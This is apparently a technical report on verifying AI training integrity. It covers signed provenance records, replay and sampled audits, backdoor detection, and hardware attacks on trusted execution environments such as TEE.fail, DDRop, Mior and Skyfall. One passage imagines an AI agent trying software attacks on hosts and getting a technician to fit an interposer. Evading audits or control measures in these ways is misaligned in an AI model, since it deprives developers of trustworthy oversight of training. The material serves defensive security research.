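*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs that keeps records from data preparation to deployment. Each stage runs in a TEE. A helper program beside the job hashes every input and output and signs a record of what the job did. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace a model back to the job that trained it, and from there to the job that cleaned the data. If somebody later finds that a data file was poisoned, the developer can follow the chain forward and list the models that depend on it. The records go into a transparency log, a shared append-only list built as a Merkle tree, so nobody can change an old entry without being detected.

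Before a job accepts an input, a verification service checks who signed its record and whether its hash matches the approved value. The service then checks the TEE's evidence and traces the input's history as far back as the developer's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system by fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a reranker (which sorts search results). In tests they call preliminary, it added less than 8% to training time, mostly from writing the records. Their TEE was on the CPU, and they leave broader coverage of GPUs and training across several machines to future work, though any large run would need both. They also assume that whoever operates the log and maintains the approved hashes is honest.

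Duddu and colleagues sign a smaller record that contains hashes of the training data, the model's architecture, the training configuration and the finished model. They tested it on six models, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, and 0.01% or less on the two larger datasets. For one text classifier, these steps took 122 milliseconds in a run of about 59 hours.

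The baseline in that comparison was already running inside SGX on a CPU, so the result leaves out the overhead of moving the training there. Still, it suggests that making the record adds little computation. Hashing 100 megabytes of images took 1.1 seconds. At that rate, a terabyte would take about three hours on one machine, and the Merkle tree makes it easy to divide the work among many machines.

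Both systems depend on the TEE's signing keys. An attacker who extracted one could sign a record for any combination of data and model. Duddu and colleagues leave that problem to the hardware makers.

### Checking a run by repeating it

An auditor can repeat part of the training if they doubt the signature or if the training GPUs have no TEE. The auditor loads a checkpoint, runs the next step on the recorded batch and compares the new weights with those the trainer recorded. Besides the weights, the checkpoint must include the optimizer's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the job's position in the dataset, because the step also depends on these.

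Even a faithful repeat of training with the same data and code may produce a different model. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs divide it differently. The small differences carry over into the next training step, and the two runs gradually diverge.

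If the auditor accepts any result that is close enough, a dishonest trainer can hide a small change within the tolerance at every step. A stricter approach is to make the trainer and the auditor produce exactly the same bits.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that the "deterministic mode" in most training software gives the same result every time on one machine, but may give a different one on another type of GPU. Their team, at the company Gensyn, wrote a library that gives identical results on different hardware. It performs every sum in a fixed order, always rounds the result of a multiplication before adding to it, and calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The fixed order makes the computation somewhat slower. The team also made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs, so that one machine can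 replay what a cluster did.

They used the library to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and released the data, the code and checkpoints from every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or a Mac and compare every bit. One machine could not feasibly replay the whole run, so they want many auditors to certify individual steps that together cover it.

A company that keeps its data and weights secret can't open its training to the public like this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an alternative in which the company records hashes of the model's internal state between blocks of layers, and a TEE later recomputes only selected blocks.

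### Checking only a sample

Replaying every step costs about as much as training the model again, so most auditors will check a sample. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, work this out for an auditor who checks ten steps out of 200. The chance is 5% with one false step, 23% with five and 41% with ten. The odds are poor against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, and an attacker might be able to fit those into a few steps.

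The trainer also must not know which steps the auditor will choose. Xia and colleagues make the trainer hash a record of every step, link the hashes and seal the chain before anyone draws the sample. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model using LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a run of 100 steps, they planted a false loss, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. The auditing program drew ten steps. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, because the trainer had reported an update of zero but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. Checking one step often means replaying several earlier ones, because the nearest checkpoint may be a few steps back.

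The researchers also tried to make sampling more efficient by focusing on steps that looked unusual in the trainer's own logs. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual 15% included nine of the 15 steps in which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only one of the 15 in which they had skipped an update. On a smaller model, this method cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests of learning-rate tampering, but increased it by 38% in a test of skipped updates. A real auditor would do worse, because the researchers chose the sample sizes using their knowledge of the attacks. A careful attacker could also smooth the logs to hide the tampered steps.

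In separate tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. The auditor needed the same type of GPU and software as the trainer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the full system slowed training by 13% on short sequences and 50% on the longest ones tested, almost entirely because of the deterministic mode. Each recording stage added less than 1%.

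Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a much lower overhead for determinism, 1.6 to 8.2% for a Llama model of similar size on eight H100s, so the overhead seems to depend heavily on the software and setup. But they also warn that the deterministic settings available now cut communication bandwidth by 64 to 89% for tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across several GPUs.

### Approximate checks during training

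An audit after the run may find the problem only when the developer has already paid for all the computation. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor can check each step as soon as the trainer finishes it. The trainer hands over the weights from before and after the step, along with the batch and settings that they claim to have used. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layer, or the last few, and accepts if

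‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖₂ < ε

The left side is the ordinary distance between the two sets of weights for those layers, and ε is a threshold based on how much honest runs differ. Freezing the earlier layers doesn't affect the check for a single step, because both parties calculate the update from the same starting weights. Over several steps, the auditor's frozen layers fall out of date and the check becomes less reliable.

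The researchers tested fine-tuning on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They put backdoor triggers in between 10% and 100% of a batch. Their abstract mentions triggers in "up to 10%" of the training data, but 10% was the lowest rate they tried. At that rate, checking the last layer alone revealed a clear difference in most of the models. For Llama 3.2 1B, the difference appeared only at 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. At best, on Falcon3-1B, the check was three times faster than a training step.

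It is hard to say whether the method would catch a realistic attack on pretraining. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,700 tokens, so one would make up less than 0.2% of a million-token batch, far below any share that Seddik and colleagues tested. The method also needs identical hardware on both sides and is poorly suited to LoRA, which normally doesn't change the last layer.

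*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a TEE on the CPU to certify that training on a GPU without one is differentially private, which guarantees that no single training record has much effect on the model. The trainer has to limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise to the average. These steps make the model less accurate, so a dishonest trainer has a reason to skip them.

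In their design, the GPU does the expensive work of calculating and averaging the size-limited gradients. It sends the average to the TEE, which holds the official copy of the weights and generates the noise. Only after the average arrives does the TEE secretly decide, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute it. If the GPU cheats on M steps, the chance that the TEE checks at least one of them is

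P = 1 − 0.9^M

This comes to 99.5% for 50 false steps, but only 41% for five and 10% for one. The TEE runs the checks while training continues and certifies the model only after they all pass. On small language models, the system was 4.4 to 14.9% slower than the same private training without checks. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE would have taken eight to nine times as long.

The CPU and the GPU round differently, so the TEE cannot require their results to match exactly. The differences were tiny at most steps but about ten times larger at a few, and a tolerance wide enough for those few would allow too much tampering on the GPU at all the others. The TEE therefore recalculates the unusual steps at higher precision. It also keeps a running total of the differences it has accepted and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit.

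Ge and colleagues tolerate fewer than 50 false steps because their simulated cheaters, who were trying to get a better model, gained little accuracy from so few. Somebody planting a backdoor might need fewer steps, and a 10% checking rate would then be too low.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With recomputation, either an auditor or a TEE has to see the training data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the secret values behind it, would remove that need. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how this could work for training. The developer keeps the dataset private, publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which could be a Merkle root, and proves that a public training algorithm produced the model from that dataset.

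Proving training steps is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives figures for VeriLoRA, which proves LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the slower rate, proving 10,000 steps would take the GPU about a month.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that these systems work with exact arithmetic, so they must first convert the model into a form without floating-point rounding. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

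Their own design would prove randomly chosen pieces of the actual floating-point calculation. To stop a trainer from inventing a consistent set of records for a run that never took place, it would compare the records with network traffic captured by a device the auditor installs between servers. The device could not capture traffic between GPUs inside one server. They estimate that the system would slow training by less than 10% and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list 13 unsolved problems, so the design is still a research plan.

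### Data that were poisoned before approval

All of these methods compare a run with what the developer declared. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the poisoned documents were already in the third shard when the developer approved the dataset. The approved root is then 4c. The job also computes 4c, the TEE signs a valid record and every replayed step matches, so the poisoning goes undetected. Xia and colleagues exclude this attack from their system's scope, while Duddu and colleagues rely on outside organisations to certify that a dataset is good.

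Signed records could help a little with this. Duddu and colleagues' method can attest the result of any check written in Python, so a developer could prove that a particular poison filter had examined the exact data used in training. Nobody could then skip the filter unnoticed. But the proof would not show that the filter had found all the poison, and the Phantom Transfer experiment suggests that the filter might miss some.

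## How trusted execution environments have been broken

An attestation, and the signed training records that depend on it, can be trusted only if nobody outside the TEE can copy the key that signs the attestation or change the measurement it contains. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers did both on current server processors. They also found software that would accept a genuine attestation from the wrong machine.

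An attacker who can only read a job's memory may steal the data or the weights, but the model still learns what the developer intended. An attacker who can alter the memory can change the training script or a batch of data. One who can impersonate an attested machine can collect the keys to the dataset and train on whatever they like. A leak can lead to the other two attacks if it exposes a key, as in the TEE.fail attack.

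### Repeating ciphertext: TEE.fail

Intel's early version of SGX, for desktop processors, encrypted the same data differently each time the processor wrote it to memory. It could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel changed to a simpler scheme, and AMD's is similar. The ciphertext C depends only on the key K, the memory address a and the data m:

C = E(K, a, m)

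If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An observer can't decrypt it but can tell that the same value was written again.

This becomes dangerous when the pattern depends on a secret. Suppose a program keeps a small table of numbers and uses its secret key to choose which number to read next. An observer who has worked out which ciphertext belongs to which number can follow the reads and reconstruct the key.

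In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from Intel's attestation software on a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. They recorded memory traffic with an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot, and used their control of the operating system to time the recording. One signature was enough to reveal the key. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

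With that key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any software on any CPU, whether or not it ran in a TEE. A verifier relies on the attested software on the CPU to show that a GPU's report belongs to the GPU doing the work. Because the researchers could forge the CPU's attestation, they could pass off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own without breaking the GPU itself. They ran GPU workloads that passed NVIDIA's check but had no TEE protection. Their two test applications were a notebook-hosting tool and an interface to a language model, but the same method should work for a training job.

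Intel states in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature was on, but it hides ciphertext only from the hypervisor, and the interposer reads it from the wires. An attacker could therefore target the job's own keys, including the one that signs its provenance record, without the attestation key.

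### Missing writes: DDRop

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. An earlier attack, Battering RAM, interfered with that traffic by making two addresses point to the same memory location, but it worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to interfere with traffic on DDR5, the type in current servers. It uses an interposer that discards selected writes without the processor detecting the loss.

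The attack works because server TEEs don't guarantee freshness, the property that reading memory returns the latest version written. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If somebody prevents a new line from being written, the old line remains and still looks valid. In a simplified example, a training job might lower its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 and write the new value to memory. If the attack blocks that write, the job reads back the old value, 0.001, which still decrypts successfully.

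The parts cost the researchers $159 per device for a batch of ten. The attacker needs one short visit to the server and must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. After the visit, they can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded writes that Intel's trusted firmware makes when it sets up the tables controlling a virtual machine's memory. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory. They used this access in two ways:

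- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext, and put everything back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The victim kept running, and its attestation did not change.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. Intel's firmware then signed the false measurement, so the attackers did not have to steal a key.

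The forged measurement is the bigger threat to a training run. A developer's key service would find the measurement on its approved list and release the dataset's keys to a machine running a different script. If the machine joined the cluster, the all-reduce would combine its false gradients with those from the other machines.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity setting uses a stronger memory encryption scheme than the default. It stops an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine in this way, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) lists AMD SEV-SNP among the affected technologies, but the researchers demonstrated the forged attestation on TDX.

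The interposers in both attacks sit on the CPU's memory and cannot reach the memory sealed inside an H100's package. But an attacker who can write to the CPU's memory doesn't need to touch the GPU, because the CPU's memory holds the training script, the batches on their way to the GPU and the keys that protect the connection.

### A start-up check that passed: Mior

Mior breaks AMD SEV-SNP while the protection is starting up, and it needs no interposer. The researchers' page, *Mior* (2026), is dated 4 September, although the press reported the attack as newly public in mid-November.

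At start-up, a small security processor on AMD's chip fills in a table listing each memory page's owner and the operations that owner is allowed. Researchers from ETH Zurich changed the routing inside the chip so that some of these entries went to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the entries back to check them, and the card could return the right values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was never filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself.

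The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. Both methods worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. A hostile cloud operator could use the first to edit a running job and the second to pass off an altered job as the approved one.

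The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card, which a training server probably already has. The researchers modified the BIOS for their tests, which is fair because AMD tells SEV-SNP customers that they don't have to trust it. They attacked one Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135, and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too.

AMD lists 12 August 2026 as the date of its security firmware fix, but it planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker to release its own update.

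Some of the same researchers had corrupted this table at start-up twice before. One of those attacks, *RMPocalypse*, compromised the whole table by overwriting eight bytes. Mior is a separate flaw that an earlier fix did not stop. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, broke SEV-SNP's integrity in another way, using software to manipulate the stack pointer, which tells a program where its current working data is. Intel's TDX module has also had software flaws that Intel (2026) rated high in severity and released firmware updates for in August 2026.

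Trusted execution environments have already had several breaks of the same kind, so it seems safer to expect another than to assume a fully patched machine will stay secure throughout a long training run.

### Leftovers in the cache: Skyfall

Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. To save time, they predict where in the cache an item is before they finish checking its address. If an attacker causes a wrong prediction, the processor may briefly use someone else's data and leave measurable traces of it.

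*SKYFALL* describes a way to do this to confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has loaded part of the machine's saved state into the cache, and it doesn't clean up as it normally would.

The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers, which hold the values it is working on. They also recovered a disk-encryption key after changing the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to run the virtual machine one step at a time until the key appeared. The attack requires control of the hypervisor but no physical access. AMD released processor microcode dated 12 August and planned platform firmware for November.

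Skyfall reads data but doesn't change it, so by itself it threatens the secrecy of a training run more than its integrity. A leaked disk key might threaten integrity too, because ordinary disk encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A host that has the key could replace a data file with a poisoned one that decrypts correctly. A job that checks its data against an approved Merkle root would still detect the replacement, provided the attacker can't also change the root.

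### The right attestation from the wrong machine

TLS, the protocol behind most encrypted web connections, begins with a handshake in which two machines agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation that shows the client what code the other machine is running. The software has to tie the attestation to that particular connection, and in 2026 researchers showed that several products did this badly.

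In a relay attack, a developer tries to connect to an approved machine but reaches the attacker's. The attacker gets attestation evidence from the approved machine and forwards it to the developer. Because the evidence is genuine, the developer accepts it and then encrypts the data with a key that the attacker holds. A diversion attack redirects the developer's connection to a different machine that runs identical software but that somebody may have tampered with.

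In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, and found that none of the seven prevented relays. For example, some include a random number from the client in the attestation, and others include the server's public key. An attacker in the middle can pass these values along because they aren't secrets shared only by the client and the approved server.

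NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official record, covers Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI that runs on Intel and AMD. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Edgeless published its own warning on 29 July 2026.

It is less clear how easily an attacker could use the flaw. The attack on Cocos AI requires a temporary private key from the approved machine. Sardar and colleagues say that relays work without physical access. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that if the software ties the attestation to the server's certificate, an attacker can get the necessary key only through a physical attack. But this argument excludes bugs in the customer's software and unknown flaws in the TEE. Those are large exclusions, because Skyfall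 has extracted a key through software.

Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores. The relay flaw scores 7.5 out of 10, higher than several attacks on the processors themselves. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. TEE.fail has no score in their comparison, probably because the chipmakers treat it as out of scope. The missing score is not evidence that TEE.fail is harmless.

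They recommend attesting after the handshake, when the two sides share a secret they can include in the evidence. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that attests where the server's temporary key came from and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. The system needs no changes to existing applications.

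A key service that encrypts the dataset's keys to the attested public key doesn't depend on TLS, because a machine relaying the reply can't decrypt it. This protection also fails if the attacker extracts the matching private key.

| Attack | Access needed | Hardware or software affected | What an attacker can do to a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Server visit, operating system; under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Read, impersonate |
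| DDRop | Server visit, hypervisor, BIOS; $159 in parts | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | On TDX: read, alter, impersonate |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS, a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP; shown on Zen 5 | Read, alter, impersonate |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Read |
| Attested-TLS relay | Position on the network, usually an extracted key | Cocos AI, Contrast and others | Impersonate |

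### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard TEE.fail as a failure of their products. Intel repeats in its notice that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says much the same and adds that the company plans no mitigations. AMD gave a similar answer a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a response to work by a team that included De Meulemeester.

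The companies designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator is supposed to control physical access to the machines. On that view, the customer is responsible for choosing a trustworthy operator.

Many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could get such access: a rogue technician or contractor, someone who handles the server in transit, or an operator acting under a government order. Chuang and colleagues found this problem at its worst in some blockchain networks, where anyone may join with a machine at home if it passes attestation.

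For training, the researchers have the stronger argument. A training run lasts for weeks in a building where technicians replace failed parts, and the DDRop device takes minutes to install. The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable as a description of what the hardware can do. But it means that confidential computing protects customers only from their cloud provider's software and from staff who never open a server, which contradicts the common claim that it protects them from the provider.

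In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD calls another physical attack out of scope but still provides firmware fixes for it. It could do so because that attack exploited firmware, whereas TEE.fail and DDRop exploit the memory encryption built into the chip.

### What developers can do about it

Firmware updates are the main defense against Mior and Skyfall. The verifier's attestation policy must reject older versions, or vulnerable machines will keep receiving keys. But the policy can't require a fix until the server maker has delivered it. For Mior, the platform firmware was planned for at least three and a half months after AMD's first fix. In the meantime, a developer with a sensitive run on AMD processors could postpone it, move it to other hardware, or accept the risk.

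Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, so no update will stop the ciphertext from repeating. Sakurai notes that the older design resisted such attacks but that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai also considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware.

Until then, the practical defence is to keep attackers away from the servers, and to refuse machines that nobody is guarding. Ordinary attestation can't help with this, because it identifies the chip and the code but not who has the machine. Several groups have proposed adding that information:

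- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, as Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe. It covers only Intel's TEEs.
- AMD can issue a cloud provider with its own attestation key, so that a report shows which provider's machine signed it. This is mainly for cloud companies and works only with SEV-SNP.
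- Data Center Execution Assurance, which *Mind the Gap* describes, combines the chipmaker's attestation with one from the data centre's operator. According to Sakurai, it relies on a separate security module that takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond and has had flaws of its own.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of which chips are in which places. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and they vote on additions.

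Sakurai's proposal lets any organisation sign a certificate containing the unique number of each CPU it manages. The verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. The prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation.

This kind of check stops someone who runs a forged job on a server at home. Even a report signed with a stolen key carries the number of the chip the key was stolen from, so it fails if that chip isn't on the list. But an attacker who spends a few minutes with a listed server and steals its key can impersonate that server from anywhere. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so the scheme doesn't protect against a dishonest technician with access to them. Sardar and colleagues report that participants in an internet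 standards working group have also asked how the customer gets a trustworthy list of chip numbers.

Once somebody reports a stolen key, the chipmaker can revoke it, but that may take time. Sakurai points out that an organisation can withdraw its own certificate sooner. Detecting the theft is harder, because a passive interposer leaves the victim's software unchanged, and the DDRop attack restored the memory it had altered. A user called Elod asked on Intel's forum whether a physical audit and a locked enclosure could ensure that nobody had taken a machine's key before the machine was sealed. Sakurai suggests resetting the attestation secrets when the machine is installed.

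A developer who learns of a compromise halfway through a run must also decide what to do about the training already completed. The machine's signed records are no longer good evidence of how that training ran. Replaying some of the training steps on other hardware would give better evidence, because the replay doesn't depend on the stolen key.

### What a TEE is still worth against each attacker

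A TEE still gives substantial protection against an outsider who has broken into the cloud provider's management software. The intruder can't install an interposer, so they need a software flaw such as Mior or Skyfall on an unpatched machine. But an outsider who owns a suitable server can take their time attacking it and then offer it as an approved machine, so the developer should check chip numbers as well as measurements.

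TEEs don't reliably protect against a cloud operator as a company, the attacker they seemed to handle best, or against a government that can compel it to act, because either can arrange physical access to the server and control its BIOS. They still protect against most of the operator's employees, who may be able to administer a hypervisor but have no reason to be near the server. An attack would mean tampering with hardware on purpose and risking discovery, which may deter a company with a reputation to lose but probably not an intelligence service.

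These attacks mean that hardware suppliers and delivery firms could also tamper with a training run. They make no difference to a supplier of malicious packages, because those packages already run inside the TEE.

An employee who can edit the approved training code does not need to break the TEE. However, if the developer owns its data centre, some employees may have both the administrator rights and the physical access to servers that DDRop requires. Giving these to different employees would make the TEE more useful against insiders.

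An AI agent that writes training code is in the same position as that employee. An agent that administers the hosts could try the software attacks, but it would need a person to fit an interposer. A technician who receives a routine-looking work order might install one without knowing what it was.

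## What confidential training costs

Confidential computing has weaknesses but still keeps many attackers away from a training job, and a developer has to decide whether that protection is worth the slowdown. In published measurements on a single server with eight GPUs, confidential training took 11% to 48% more GPU time. One experiment found a 41-fold slowdown, but it imitated part of the encryption in software. There seems to be no published measurement of confidential training across several servers, which is how developers train their largest models.

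### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU than the B200. The GPU performed 1,570 trillion operations a second in confidential mode and 1,574 trillion without it. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds without it. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU's package, so the GPU doesn't have to decrypt them as it calculates. The delays occur when data or commands enter or leave the GPU.

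Confidential computing greatly slows copies between the CPU and the GPU, because the data passes through the bounce buffer and the CPU does its share of the encryption in software. In Yin and Wang's tests, the speed fell from 55 gigabytes a second to 11. It fell to 10 on an H200, from the older Hopper generation, so a newer GPU doesn't help much. Asad and Grunseid traced the limit on a B200 to the encryption, which uses only about one CPU core at a time for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one roughly halved the speed of copies to the GPU.

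Programmers usually avoid waiting for data to copy by fetching the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. Yin and Wang found that this stops working in confidential mode, because the instruction that should start a copy in the background makes the program wait until the copy has finished.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested a rented H100, warns that training moves much more data between the CPU and the GPU than inference (running a finished model) does. For text, the extra traffic probably matters little on a single server. If each token takes four bytes, a batch of a million tokens is 4 megabytes and crosses in 0.4 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes a second, while a training step can last several seconds. Images take up more space, and when Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers on two GPUs, encryption on the CPU took 6 to 9% of the time.

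Sending commands is a bigger problem than sending data. The CPU controls the GPU by launching kernels, which are small programs that each do one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. A training step can involve thousands of launches, and in confidential mode each one travels over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the launch time from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds on one B200, and to about 31 when all eight GPUs belonged to the same confidential virtual machine.

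The CPU can normally send commands ahead of time, so a kernel that runs for a millisecond hides the delay. A kernel that runs for only five microseconds finishes before the next command arrives, and the GPU has to wait. Programmers can avoid much of this waiting with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of launches that the GPU replays on a single command. Asad and Grunseid built a test program with 181 launches per step. Confidential mode slowed it by a factor of 2.41 without a graph and 1.04 with one.

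Collective operations slow down too. On four B200s, encryption reduced all-reduce speed from 185 gigabytes a second to 156. Asad and Grunseid report this as a 10% loss, but their figures give 16%. Short messages slowed more, with the delay for a small write between GPUs rising from 3.7 microseconds to 14.5.

Another benchmark suggests that encrypting the NVLink connections does not cause this delay. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s, which encrypt NVLink traffic, and 9 to 13 microseconds on H200s, which do not. They attribute the extra delay to fixed work that NVIDIA's closed firmware does for every exchange, whatever its size. A job that exchanges gradients in many small pieces will therefore lose more time than one that uses a few large pieces.

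Blackwell GPUs also lose a shortcut. Outside confidential mode, the NVLink switches can add up the gradients themselves. Each GPU then sends its gradient to the switch once and gets the sum back. In a ring of eight GPUs without this help, each GPU has to send

2 × (8 − 1) / 8 = 1.75

times the size of the gradient, and has to do the additions as well. Blackwell's switches handle only ciphertext in confidential mode, so they can't add anything, and the GPUs go back to passing chunks among themselves.

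Verma and Drean think this partly explains why confidential mode slowed their Blackwell servers more than their Hopper servers when running trained models, because Hopper customers trust the switches with plaintext. But an NVIDIA operations guide (2025) lists the multicast functions behind the shortcut as unsupported on eight-GPU Hopper servers too. The slower launches are a better-supported explanation, since Verma and Drean found that confidential mode made a launch take about 3.5 times as long on a B300 but only twice as long on Hopper.

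The percentage loss may also grow as GPUs improve. Yin and Wang ran the same model-serving software on two Blackwell GPUs. It lost about 10% of its speed on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner, but the path to the CPU was no faster, so waiting for the CPU path took up more of the total time.

### What the benchmarks found

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, trained two models on eight B200 GPUs. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, fine-tuned two others on eight H200s and eight B300s. Both companies sell confidential computing and would benefit if its costs looked acceptable, though Verma and Drean's results were not favorable. Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, studied six smaller models on up to eight GPUs.

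The studies use different measures. Asad and Grunseid report how much longer each step took, which translates directly into extra GPU time. Verma and Drean report the loss of throughput, the amount of training done per second. If throughput falls by a fraction L, the same training needs

1 / (1 − L)

times as much GPU time. A 21% loss means 1/0.79, or about 1.27 times as much, so the bill rises by 27%.

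The last column below applies this to a run that would cost $1 million without confidential computing, assuming that GPU time is the only cost and that confidential machines rent for the same hourly price as ordinary ones.

| Study | Hardware | Model and method | Reported result | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | Step time up 11% | $1.11 million |
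| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter dense model, bf16 | Step time up 13% | $1.13 million |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same dense model, FP8 | Step time up 24% | $1.24 million |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | Throughput down 18.0% | $1.22 million |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | Throughput down 21.0% | $1.27 million |
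| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Throughput down 29.7% | $1.42 million |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | Throughput down 32.3% | $1.48 million |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 3.03 times slower | $3.03 million |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | Average of six models | 8.68 times slower | $8.68 million |
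| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6 times slower | $41.6 million |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture of experts sends each token through only some of its parts. The bf16 format stores each number in 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8.

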